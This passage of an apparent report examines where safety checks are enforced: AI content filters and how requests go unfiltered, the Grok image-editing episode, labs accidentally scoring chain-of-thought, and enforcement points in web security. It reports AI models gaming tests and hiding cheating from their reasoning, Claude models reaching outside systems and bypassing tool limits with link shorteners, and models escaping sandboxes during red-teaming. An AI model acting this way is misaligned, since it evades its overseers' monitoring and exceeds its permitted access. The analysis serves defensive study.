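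An administrator can set a floor for the organisation or for a folder of projects, but at those levels it applies only to templates. Google Cloud refuses to create or update a template that is less strict than the floor. That setting alone doesn't screen anyone's prompts. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* states that inspection of prompts and answers is "enforced only at the project level". If the summary tool's project has no such enforcement and its developer never names a template, the forbidden request will reach Gemini unscreened, however strict the organisation's floor is.

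Google Cloud lets administrators set a floor, or minimum, for every project's templates, but a project can opt out of it. A project can inherit the organisation's or folder's settings, replace them with custom ones, or disable them. If two levels conflict, the lower level's settings apply.

Changing these settings requires a permission, which an organisation could withhold from its project teams to make the inherited setting much harder to avoid. The administrator would need to know who already has the permission, since several roles may include it.

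Even a project with a floor setting may not block anything, because the "inspect only" option records a violation and lets the request continue. This is sensible for a trial week, when the team wants to count false alarms before it starts blocking requests, but somebody has to remember to change the setting afterward.

### The arrangements side by side

| Provider and filter | Arrangement | How a request can go unfiltered | Page and date |
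|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation | Separate service, or scores requested with the answer | The developer doesn't ask, or ignores the scores | OpenAI, copy of 27 August 2026 |
| OpenAI, blocks for cyber misuse | Imposed by the provider | The activity stays below OpenAI's threshold | OpenAI, undated |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | On by default | An approved customer turns it off | Microsoft, undated |
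| Amazon, checks for agents | Separate service | The developer omits a step | AWS, 16 June 2026 |
| Amazon, permission policy | Named in the request, with other requests refused | The caller has a role without the condition, or leaves text untagged | AWS, 18 March 2025 |
| Amazon, organisation-wide guardrail | Imposed by an administrator | The administrator omits a model or region, or trusts input tags | AWS, 3 April 2026 |
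| Amazon, `bedrock-mantle` | No built-in guardrail | The developer doesn't call a separate service | AWS, copy of 27 November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, template | Named in the request | The developer doesn't name one | Google Cloud, undated |
| Google Cloud, floor setting | Imposed within a project | The project disables it or only inspects | Google Cloud, copy of 15 August 2026 |

You therefore can't reliably tell from the provider's name whether an application is filtered. Filtering differs across all four Amazon rows, and a company can use all four interfaces at once.

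### Grok's image limits in January 2026

The companies in the table sell models to developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also ran its own applications, so it controlled every public route to its image editor and could not blame a missing check on a customer's code.

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the results as public replies. On 9 January, Grok began responding to image requests in replies with a message that the feature was only for paying subscribers. Reporters at The Verge found that free users could still edit images through the other three entry points, which were a button on X, the standalone Grok app and Grok's website.

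The paywall was also the wrong rule for this harm, because subscribers could still make the same pictures in replies. Extending it to the other three routes would have reduced the number of people who could misuse the editor, but it would not have protected anyone from paying subscribers.

On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users, and that X would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Guardian reporters then used the standalone version of Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them undressing to bikinis. Reuters journalists who tested Grok later in January also obtained sexualised images, in some cases after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

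The Guardian's result seems to repeat the earlier gap, in which a restriction covered X better than it covered the standalone product. The Reuters result is harder to classify from outside, because a filter may have run and failed to recognise the request. If all four routes used the same image model, a check placed beside that model would at least have applied the same rule to each route.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

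### Whether the provider or the developer should be responsible

Providers mostly present content filtering as help for developers, who decide what to do. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the moderation model's primary purpose is "to help developers protect their users". Microsoft supplies a default filter but makes customers responsible for ensuring that their applications follow its code of conduct.

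There is a good case for adjustable filters. A crime novelist's writing tool needs violence that would be out of place in a homework helper, and a team that reviews abusive messages must be able to send them to a model. The developer knows which application it is building, while the provider sees only text. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful subject.

The classifiers also make a lot of mistakes. OpenAI rates its moderation model by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier scores 1. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags. On OpenAI's text tests, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content but 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These tests are from the model's release in September 2024, and newer filters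 may do better. At the lower scores, a provider that automatically blocked every flagged message would either refuse many harmless users or set the threshold so high that it missed much of the harm.

The objection to optional filters is that they protect the applications whose developers were already careful. To take invented numbers, suppose 100 developers build on the same model. Eighty use the filter, and their applications each get ten forbidden requests a day. The other 20 don't, and their applications each get 40, because people who want forbidden answers look for applications that give them. The filter then covers 80% of the applications but only half of the forbidden requests, 800 out of 1,600. If the provider switched the filter on by default and half of those 20 developers left it on, it would cover 75% of the requests, provided the users didn't move to other applications. The share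 of developers who use a filter overstates the protection whenever misuse is concentrated in applications without one.

The argument that developers know their users is also weaker when the person harmed isn't a user. The women in the photographs that people gave to Grok had not chosen the application or agreed to its settings. For harms like that, a provider has a stronger reason to impose a rule that no developer can relax.

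For most other content, Microsoft's arrangement seems the best compromise of those in the table. It protects users of the summary tool even though the developer never thought about filtering, while the novelist's tool can have a looser setting and the abuse team can apply for a still looser one. The application form burdens small developers with legitimate needs and lets Microsoft decide which needs count, but it is easier for one unusual customer to request an exception than for every ordinary customer to remember to add a filter.

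A provider can impose a filter only on models that run on its own servers. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without the hosted filter. The weights retain the effects of training the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has them can change that behavior with further training. AWS lets customers use ApplyGuardrail with models they host themselves, but the customer's code has to call it because prompts to a self-hosted model don't pass through Bedrock.

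## Rules inside AI laboratories that every team must apply itself

The companies that train these models also have rules that work only if each of their teams applies them. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers, from affecting its scores in training, but both have scored this reasoning by accident.

### Why the scorer shouldn't see the reasoning

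In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt (called an episode), and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The scorer may run a simple test, such as checking whether the model's code works, or be another language model that reads the attempt and scores it.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a program so that it passes its tests. In one episode, it writes that it can't find the bug and will change the test so that it always passes, then does so. In another, it makes the same change without mentioning a plan. A scorer that sees only the finished work gives both the same mark. If the scorer also sees the reasoning, it will probably mark down the first, and training will then favour the second. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security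 efforts* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that training on the reasoning might teach a model to hide how it actually reasons.

Let *s*(*a*, *r*) be the score for an episode with actions *a* and reasoning *r*. The rule is that *s*(*a*, *r*) = *s*(*a*, *r′*) for any other reasoning *r′*. Training will still change how the model reasons, because reasoning raises the score when it leads to better actions, but not when it merely reads well.

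Honest reasoning is worth protecting because people use it to catch cheating. In March 2025 OpenAI described a monitor that read an agent's reasoning, actions and final answers on programming tasks. It flagged attempts to subvert the tests very well. During training, the agent had found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all its training environments.

There is also some evidence that scoring a model's text changes how the model writes it. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. These notes and caveats appeared in ordinary output, which Anthropic intends to score, but a model whose reasoning was scored might start writing its reasoning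 for the reviewer too.

### One rule and many environments

A laboratory trains a model in many environments, each with its own tasks, tools and way of scoring. In the terms used for Railway, the protected operation is scoring an episode, the check is the step that removes the reasoning first, and each environment is a separate entry point. In this invented example, one environment includes that step and the other doesn't:

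```
# coding_env.py: passes on the finished work
def reward(episode):
    return scorer.score(episode.task, episode.final_work)

# spreadsheet_env.py: passes on everything, including the reasoning
def reward(episode):
    return scorer.score(episode.task, episode.transcript)
```

Both functions run and return sensible scores, and the model improves at both kinds of task. The laboratory can't delete the reasoning as soon as the model writes it, because its monitors need to read it. The full transcript is therefore available to anyone writing a reward function, and passing it on whole is easiest.

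### Accidental scoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its RL episodes. The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM environments. In some cases the scorer was a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people would prefer and so might well reward reasoning for looking good. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

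Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, cites Anthropic's account of it in the system card (the report published with the model). The error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic missed a far larger error in the same model, and that one lasted into the training of Mythos Preview.

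Anthropic later traced the accidental training on reasoning to "several misconfigurations" in the software that runs its environments, where messy code had built up. The company was also producing environments faster than it could vet them. It did review environments before training, but it describes checking for chances to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its rewards. An environment could pass both checks and still send the model's reasoning to its scorer.

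In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems of all kinds, from broken tasks to rewards that a model could game. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Environments and rewards must now follow a common specification, and Anthropic added technical measures against accidental training on reasoning. The new process still relies partly on people, and Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

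Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found its errors by building a system to detect this kind of training automatically and using it to scan earlier runs. Some of the language models OpenAI uses as scorers had seen the reasoning of several models it later released. For one of these, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the scorer that saw its reasoning handled 1.5% of episodes, although Redwood couldn't tell whether that meant 1.5% of all the model's RL or of one portion.

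In an earlier post on Anthropic, Redwood had congratulated OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" at keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Redwood follows this subject closely and had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard on it, but an outsider couldn't have seen the error. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it either until it had a tool to detect it.

### Redwood's criticism and its guess about the cause

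Redwood argues that a company which repeatedly breaks a rule it means to follow can't be confident the rest of its development is going to plan. It doesn't argue that the 8% made Mythos Preview dangerous, but it does argue that similar mistakes with more capable models could be fatal. For example, a company might accidentally train on the tests it uses to judge a model's behaviour, or fail to monitor a small part of the model's traffic. Redwood expects these mistakes to become more common as AI systems do more of the development work, because those systems mostly optimize for whatever somebody might check.

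Redwood also offers a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the reasoning being readable, so protecting it wasn't a top priority, and Redwood thinks Anthropic is more careful with the parts of its safety plan it considers more important. For an older model, Claude Opus 4, the rule seems to have been unclear. Redwood attributes that exposure to Anthropic not having decided whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning at all, a problem that no enforcement point could fix.

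Redwood describes its account of how the larger error arose as "wildly" speculative. In this account, many groups were building environments in parallel, each could make the mistake independently, and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them avoided it. Anthropic later gave an explanation that partly fits, citing several misconfigurations and a review system under strain. But a few faults in shared software could also have exposed the reasoning in three whole areas without each team making its own mistake. Anthropic's explanation doesn't make clear who was responsible for what.

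Redwood estimates that somebody could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments in a couple of weeks. These are guesses by people who haven't seen Anthropic's code, and the work probably looks easier in hindsight. But even five times as much work would have been a small amount for a company that later stopped changing its environments for a month.

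### Two ways to test for exposed reasoning

Redwood first proposes drawing 100 random samples of exactly what the scorers receive and having someone read them. If a share *p* of episodes is exposed, the chance that *n* samples include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Error | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
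| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | About 30,000 or more |

An afternoon of reading would almost certainly have caught the 8% error, provided the reader knew that reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. Random sampling would not realistically catch the smallest error. Redwood suggests focusing some of the audit on the parts of training that influence a model most, such as the end, where that error occurred.

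Sampling by environment would make the test much more efficient. If an environment treats all its episodes alike, one sample from that environment is enough, even if the training run rarely uses it. That sample would miss any later change to the environment's settings, so somebody would have to repeat the test after each change. Redwood points out that before the first training run, a laboratory may not yet have a representative set of environments to sample.

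The second proposal needs no human reader. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning, and scores it again. If the scorer can't see the reasoning, the score should stay the same. This tests *s*(*a*, *r*) = *s*(*a*, *r′*) directly, and a laboratory could run the test on a very large number of episodes.

A language model acting as scorer may give the same episode a 7 one time and an 8 the next, so the program would need to score each version several times and look for a difference larger than the usual variation. A scorer that receives the reasoning might also ignore it unless it contains something alarming, so adding a confession of cheating would be a better test than swapping one dull paragraph for another. An even simpler test would be to put a random string in the reasoning and search for it in the scorer's input, which would reveal the exposure even if the score didn't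 change.

These tests find gaps only after somebody has written the reward function. The training system could prevent the gaps by removing the reasoning before it passes an episode to any environment's scoring code, and sending the full transcript only to the monitors. The developer of `spreadsheet_env.py` could then pass on everything the scoring code receives without exposing the reasoning.

### Whether the accidents changed the models

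Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to keep secrets. In one test, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning. This suggests the model wasn't using the exact words as a private code, at least in mathematics. But a model could pass that test and still leave anything that would look bad out of its written reasoning.

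A reader of Redwood's post proposed comparing the model's reasoning in the three exposed areas with its reasoning on software engineering, which the error didn't affect. It's a good idea, but the areas involve different kinds of task, and a habit learned in one area may spread to the others. Comparing the gap between areas in an affected model with the same gap in an unaffected one would account for the difference in tasks, but not for habits that spread.

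OpenAI investigated its own accident in more detail and found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Its main evidence was that showing the scorer the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave, and that a score OpenAI uses for monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this score was unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

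OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis, which removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern is that the analysis could miss small effects. OpenAI found that scorers with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two scorers without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood argues that if those two disagree around 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changed the score 1% of the time.

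Redwood describes a case consistent with everything OpenAI measured. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the scorer penalizes it only in those. During training, the model stops mentioning the wish but otherwise reasons as before, so the monitorability score doesn't change. The penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood prints a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Frontier training runs are so large that even this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood guesses that the run involved ten trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), in which case 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens.

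OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning and looked for changes. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood finds these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks rare admissions of bad intent might respond to training at a different speed. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely, though they couldn't share their reasons. Redwood's reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed concerning statements of this sort at perhaps 3%.

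That estimate seems reasonable, but it depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood acknowledges that the analysis would not at all convince someone who assumed OpenAI was selecting its evidence to persuade readers. For instance, OpenAI keeps the size of the training run secret from readers for commercial reasons.

Even a laboratory that never showed reasoning to a scorer might end up with reasoning that people can't rely on. OpenAI trains some models partly on the outputs of earlier ones, which may pass on bad habits. Training on the visible answer can also change the hidden reasoning, because a model doesn't sharply separate the two. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, and that such indirect pressure explains more of the difference than the accidents do. Redwood therefore warns against focusing too much on this one rule.

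### Internet access, from configuration to network limits

Each environment's builder also had to keep models off the internet. In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Claude was told in all four prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environments, all built by the same outside partner, left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

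The restriction consisted of a network limit that nobody had set up correctly and a false statement that the models had no internet access. That statement didn't forbid them to use the internet. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have made things worse by leading the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

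The open connection went unnoticed for months. Anthropic started reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, when it found signs of internet access. The oldest of the four incidents dated from January, but it was found only in August. Trying to load a public web page from inside each environment before the test began would probably have revealed the problem.

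By the end of August, Anthropic had set a new default for these evaluations: the environment can make no outside connection except to the model. Evaluators must verify this before every evaluation, and Anthropic considers exceptions for tests that need the internet. Anthropic's own computing clusters also block all outgoing traffic by default, most likely because of a security effort that began in April, before it discovered the incidents.

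In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, with minimal real-world impact. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and in others it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Those limits applied only to that tool and didn't determine what the model could reach. Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

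Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October that, after a series of incidents, OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet infrastructure security. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, training without live internet access was part of its standard approach.

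| Restriction | Earlier form | Form by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No internet in Anthropic's hacking evaluations | A setting in each environment, and a statement in the prompt | Network limit by default, verified before each evaluation |
| Limits on web use in Anthropic's other internal evaluations | Restrictions in particular tools and on particular sites, and the model's own judgement | No live web access |
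| No internet in OpenAI's frontier training | No general ban | Network limit |
| Staying within the scope of a hacking test | Not stated in the four incidents | An instruction in every prompt, with a monitor that can end the test |
| Keeping reasoning from the scorer | A step in each environment | A common specification and reviews at Anthropic, and an automatic detector at OpenAI |

Only the first three became network limits. A firewall (a filter on network traffic) can block a program's internet access without any information about the program's purpose. It can't as easily keep a model's reasoning from reaching a scorer, because both may sit inside the same training system and legitimately exchange other data. A firewall also can't express every rule about scope. For example, two machines may both belong to an exercise, but a model may be allowed to read files on one of them and not delete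 them.

Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the official ones. Without these controls, an employee could skip the usual monitor by accident, as the summary tool skipped the filter.

Network limits can have gaps too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

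OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The training system could enforce this by not continuing a run until someone has approved the document.

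## Which enforcement points hold

If the training system refused to continue an unapproved run, the rule would hold however many teams were starting runs. Railway's repair works the same way, because the delay is now part of the deletion. Both put the check at the resource, which here means the database, model or other system that carries out the protected operation. The general argument for doing this has four premises:

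1. If a check is up to the callers, some of them will omit it.
2. Callers and routes multiply.
3. A check at the resource runs whoever calls.
4. The resource has enough information to decide.

If all four are true, the check belongs at the resource.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is safe because it requires only that developers or agents sometimes omit checks. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens in general, but banking apps have shipped without a working certificate check, and all three agents that DryRun tested left the login check off their games' WebSockets.

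The second premise is a prediction that can fail. A finished program that one person maintains may keep the same two callers for ten years. The prediction is much more likely to hold for services that other people build on. Supabase (2026), the hosted database service, lists six ways to create a table, from a web editor to an AI coding tool. When the company started, a person reviewed each new table. Now agents and scripts create many of them, often without anyone reading the change.

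The third premise is nearly true by definition, but it has exceptions. In Postgres, the database that Supabase hosts, superusers and, by default, table owners are exempt from the rules on individual rows. People also copy data, and a rule on the customer table doesn't protect a spreadsheet exported from it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A database receives the caller's identity, a command and the rows the command would affect, but seldom the reason for the command. A hospital receptionist who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity sends the same query as one who is booking the neighbour's appointment. At PocketOS, nothing in the request to Railway showed that the agent was supposed to be working on staging. The caller usually has this information, but is the least suitable party to rely on to enforce the rule.

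So the argument supports only the conclusion that rules about who may do what, how often, and whether the action can be undone belong at the resource. A rule about purpose, or about what happened to the data beforehand, can work there only if each request carries evidence the caller can't forge.

### Safe types at Google

Google uses types in this way to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that runs an attacker's code inside a trusted web page. Suppose a search page takes the search term from the link and writes it into the page. An attacker can send someone a link whose search term is code, and the victim's browser will run it with access to that person's data on the site. The page has to sanitise the term first by removing anything the browser could run. But the browser function that writes to the page can't check whether this has happened, because sanitised and unsanitised terms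 are both strings.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes how Google's compiler rejects direct calls to browser functions that might run injected code. Developers can't submit code that doesn't compile. The replacement functions accept only special types such as `SafeHtml`. A few builder functions can produce a `SafeHtml`, for example by sanitising a string or by using text the programmer typed into the source code.

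```
document.write(searchTerm);                                  // rejected
safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(searchTerm));  // accepted
```

A value of this type shows that the check has run. A developer who forgets to sanitise gets an error within moments, often with a suggested correction. The company with the chat page could similarly make its model client accept only a `ScreenedPrompt`, which only `screen` can produce. The summary tool would then have failed the first time its developer ran it.

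In one Google product, people found 10 XSS flaws of this kind in the year before the team adopted the types, 2 during the year of adoption, and 1 in the year after. If each of the 11 flaws from the years before and after had been equally likely to turn up in either year, the chance of the later year having one or none would be about 0.6%, so luck is a poor explanation. Other causes are harder to rule out. The team was one of the first to follow the new practices strictly, and a few dozen engineers who spend a year rewriting code with XSS in mind would probably remove some flaws even without the new types.

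Later results strengthen the case for the types. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) reports that hundreds of Google's web applications together average less than one XSS report a year. Google applied the same idea to database queries to prevent SQL injection, and the hundreds of applications that use the safe interface have had no reported case in more than a decade. These figures count only reported flaws, but Google pays outsiders to report them, so many people are looking.

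The remaining flaws were increasingly in old code. When Google introduced each new compiler check, it exempted existing files so they would still compile, and a security team controlled the list of exemptions. By the end of 2020, the list covered less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files. Over this period, XSS made up a shrinking share of serious outside reports, and a growing share of the XSS reports concerned code that didn't use the safe functions. Both trends are roughly what one would expect if the checks worked where they ran.

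A programmer can still get around the types. JavaScript's type systems let a developer tell the compiler to treat a value as something it isn't, and Wang and colleagues give a two-line example. Kern describes a function that rebuilds an untrusted string one character at a time from approved characters. Google tolerates these gaps because the types are meant to catch honest mistakes, and a reviewer would notice such strange code. That reasoning is less reassuring for coding agents. Some agents weakened protections to clear errors in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited, and an agent might get around a type error in the same way in a project where nobody reviews the code.

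Part of Google's work became Trusted Types, a web standard that makes the browser check a value's type as the page runs. The browser does this inside the functions the standard covers, so bypassing the compiler's check is no longer enough to get an unsafe value through.

### A receipt that anyone could write

Next.js is a framework for building websites. Its middleware runs before a page does, and some developers used it to check whether a visitor was logged in. Middleware could also send requests to the same site, which would have triggered it again, so Next.js added an internal marker to these requests to show that the middleware had already run.

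Next.js also accepted that marker from outsiders, so anyone who added it to a request could skip the middleware and any login check inside it. The US government's National Vulnerability Database describes the flaw in *CVE-2025-29927 Detail*. Like `SafeHtml`, the marker was evidence that an earlier step had run, but callers could make their own.

A developer who applied the graph test to their own code would have found the login check in front of every page, so the code would have passed. The path that bypassed the check was inside the framework, where few developers would think to look.

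Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that the flaw affected sites whose owners ran Next.js on their own servers. Sites hosted by Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare Workers were safe because those companies handle routing in a separate system. Vercel calls its own platform "incidentally invulnerable". The same login check could therefore have held on Vercel and been bypassed on a company's own server.

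Two researchers reported the flaw on 27 February 2025. Vercel's engineers confirmed it on 14 March, released the first patches three days later, and published the vulnerability on 21 March. A site that relied on middleware alone had no other defence during those weeks. If the functions that fetched its data had also checked who was making the request, an attacker who bypassed the middleware would have reached a page without any private data.

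Vercel advises developers not to make middleware their only protection. Next.js has since renamed it Proxy, partly because people misunderstood its purpose, and *Renaming Middleware to Proxy* recommends the feature only as a last resort. Next.js still documents it as useful for quick checks, such as redirecting visitors according to their permissions, but not as a full authorisation system. This seems right, because an early check saves the visitor a wait and the server some work, and it does no harm unless somebody mistakes it for the full authorisation check.

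### The right place with the wrong rules

Applications built with Lovable often have no server of their own. The page in the visitor's browser queries a Supabase database directly, and anyone can alter a query before sending it. Protection therefore has to come from row-level security, a Postgres feature that decides which rows each caller may read or change. This enforcement point holds because Postgres applies the rules to ordinary callers whichever page or script sends the query.

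In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that one Lovable-built site would give its whole table of users to anyone who changed a query. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase, which found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 of them (10.3%). The scan covered only home pages and never logged in, so it probably missed many others. Three of Palmer's six example endpoints are calls to functions rather than tables, and row rules don't directly control those, so the 303 may include several kinds of gap.

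Some tables had no row rules. Others had rules that allowed too much, and these are harder for a tool to find. Both of the rules below are valid:

```
-- users can read their own messages
create policy own_rows on messages
  for select using (auth.uid() = user_id);

-- everyone can read every message
create policy all_rows on messages
  for select using (true);
```

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scanner. By Palmer's account, it checked only that a table had some rule, so it would have accepted either of these. A month later Palmer returned to the first site and found that row rules now seemed to work for logged-in users. A request with no login could still read everything and add a record marked as paid.

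Lovable disputes that this was a vulnerability in its product, on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025). That arrangement might be fair between a database company and a professional developer, but it is much less fair to people who use Lovable because they can't program. They would have to know that row rules exist before they could ask for them.

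Supabase changed its defaults in stages. By the time of its January review (Supabase, 2026), row-level security was on by default for tables created in the dashboard. Tables created by other routes got it only if the owner had set up a trigger to turn it on, so Supabase had protected the dashboard and left the other routes to the customer, much as Railway had with deletions.

The change Supabase announced in April applies no matter how a table is created. Previously, the company's web interface could reach any new table in the standard `public` area as soon as it was created. Under the new default, Postgres blocks that access until someone grants it with an explicit command. Supabase made this the default for new projects from 30 May 2026 and scheduled it for existing projects on 30 October. Tables that already existed keep their old access.

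A grant determines whether a caller can use a table at all, while row rules determine which rows the caller gets. Granting access to a table with the rule `using (true)` would expose it as before. The new error message includes the exact command to grant the missing access, so that an agent can correct itself. In Supabase's example, the command gives read access to `anon`, the role for visitors who haven't logged in. An agent trying only to clear the error could run it without checking whether those visitors should see the table, which would leave the row rules as the only protection.

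Lovable has also lost a check on its own servers. SoftwareSeni's *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* quotes the company's explanation that, while merging its permission systems in February 2026, it "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects". Lovable had closed this gap once before.

### Seven enforcement points compared

| Enforcement point | Guarantee | Assumption | Documented failure | Main cost |
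|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's own code | Protects only the calls whose authors included the check | Every developer and agent remembers | Trillian never asked OpenSSL whether a certificate was valid | A little work at every call, forever |
| Library types | Code without the check doesn't compile | Everyone runs the compiler check, and nobody forces a type | Google's exempted old code kept producing XSS flaws | About a year of rewriting for one large product |
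| Web middleware | Runs before the pages it covers | The framework always runs it, and the data has no other route | Next.js, 2025 | Little code, plus a second check near the data |
| Server or gateway | Checks and records everything sent through it | Callers can't reach the resource another way | Lovable's reopened chats, 2026 | Delay on each request, and an outage if it breaks |
| Database row rules | Apply to ordinary queries from any program | The rules are right, and few callers are exempt | Lovable-built projects, 2025 | Writing and testing rules for every table |
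| Credentials | No route works without the right one | Narrow ones exist, and no broad one is within reach | The PocketOS token | Issuing, renewing and revoking them |
| Network | A blocked program can't connect | The settings are right, and permitted machines behave | The open connection in Anthropic's hacking tests | Legitimate connections fail too |

The failures in the upper rows are mostly skipped checks. In the lower rows, the check usually runs but applies a bad rule, or is misconfigured. That is still an improvement because a shared rule is easier to correct, but moving a check closer to the resource doesn't improve its rule.

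Credentials and network limits are most useful for stopping callers from bypassing another check. The company with the chat page can't change its provider's model, but it can keep the provider's API key on a single server and have that server run `screen`. If neither the chat page nor the summary tool has a key, both must go through the server, which becomes the resource for the company's own callers. In Dhuri's experiment, the gate blocked every forbidden request that agents sent through it, but an agent with another connection to the service could have avoided the gate.

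To support this arrangement, Supabase lets owners limit which network addresses can connect directly to the database, issue several secret keys, and revoke one key without affecting the others. It also automatically revokes a key in the new format if it appears in a public GitHub repository. None of this would help with a key in a private file on a laptop, which is closer to what happened at PocketOS.

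### Judging what a request is for

A gateway can also receive information that a database lacks. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) tested a second language model as a judge. The judge reads an agent's task and proposed action, then answers "allow" or "block". If the task is to summarise meeting notes and the agent tries to download and run a program, the judge should answer "block", even if the agent has permission to download and run programs.

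The five language models that Ge tried as judges blocked between 93.0% and 98.5% of actions caused by malicious instructions in the agent's input or in stored documents. They did worse with malicious plug-ins, which do the task they advertise but also do something harmful, such as sending a copy of the data elsewhere. The judges also wrongly blocked legitimate actions, at rates from 1.9% for two models working in sequence to 37.7% for one small model alone.

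These results probably overstate how well the judges perform. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the test cases and was also one of the judges, Ge alone checked a sample of the labels, and none of the simulated attackers adapted to the judge. About half of the cases in the main test were malicious, far more than in ordinary use.

Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 actions are malicious and that GPT-4o-mini performs as it did on Ge's Chinese test cases, refusing 93% of malicious actions and 3.2% of legitimate ones. It would refuse 93 malicious actions and about 317 legitimate ones, and let 7 malicious ones through. Fewer than a quarter of its refusals would be correct, and someone reviewing them would soon get used to overruling the judge.

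A judge can therefore supply some of what the fourth premise lacks, but its output is only a guess. An attacker can defeat the judge, and it has no effect on actions that never pass through it. It seems best used on top of narrow credentials and row rules, which limit the damage when the guess is wrong.

### Verifying coverage

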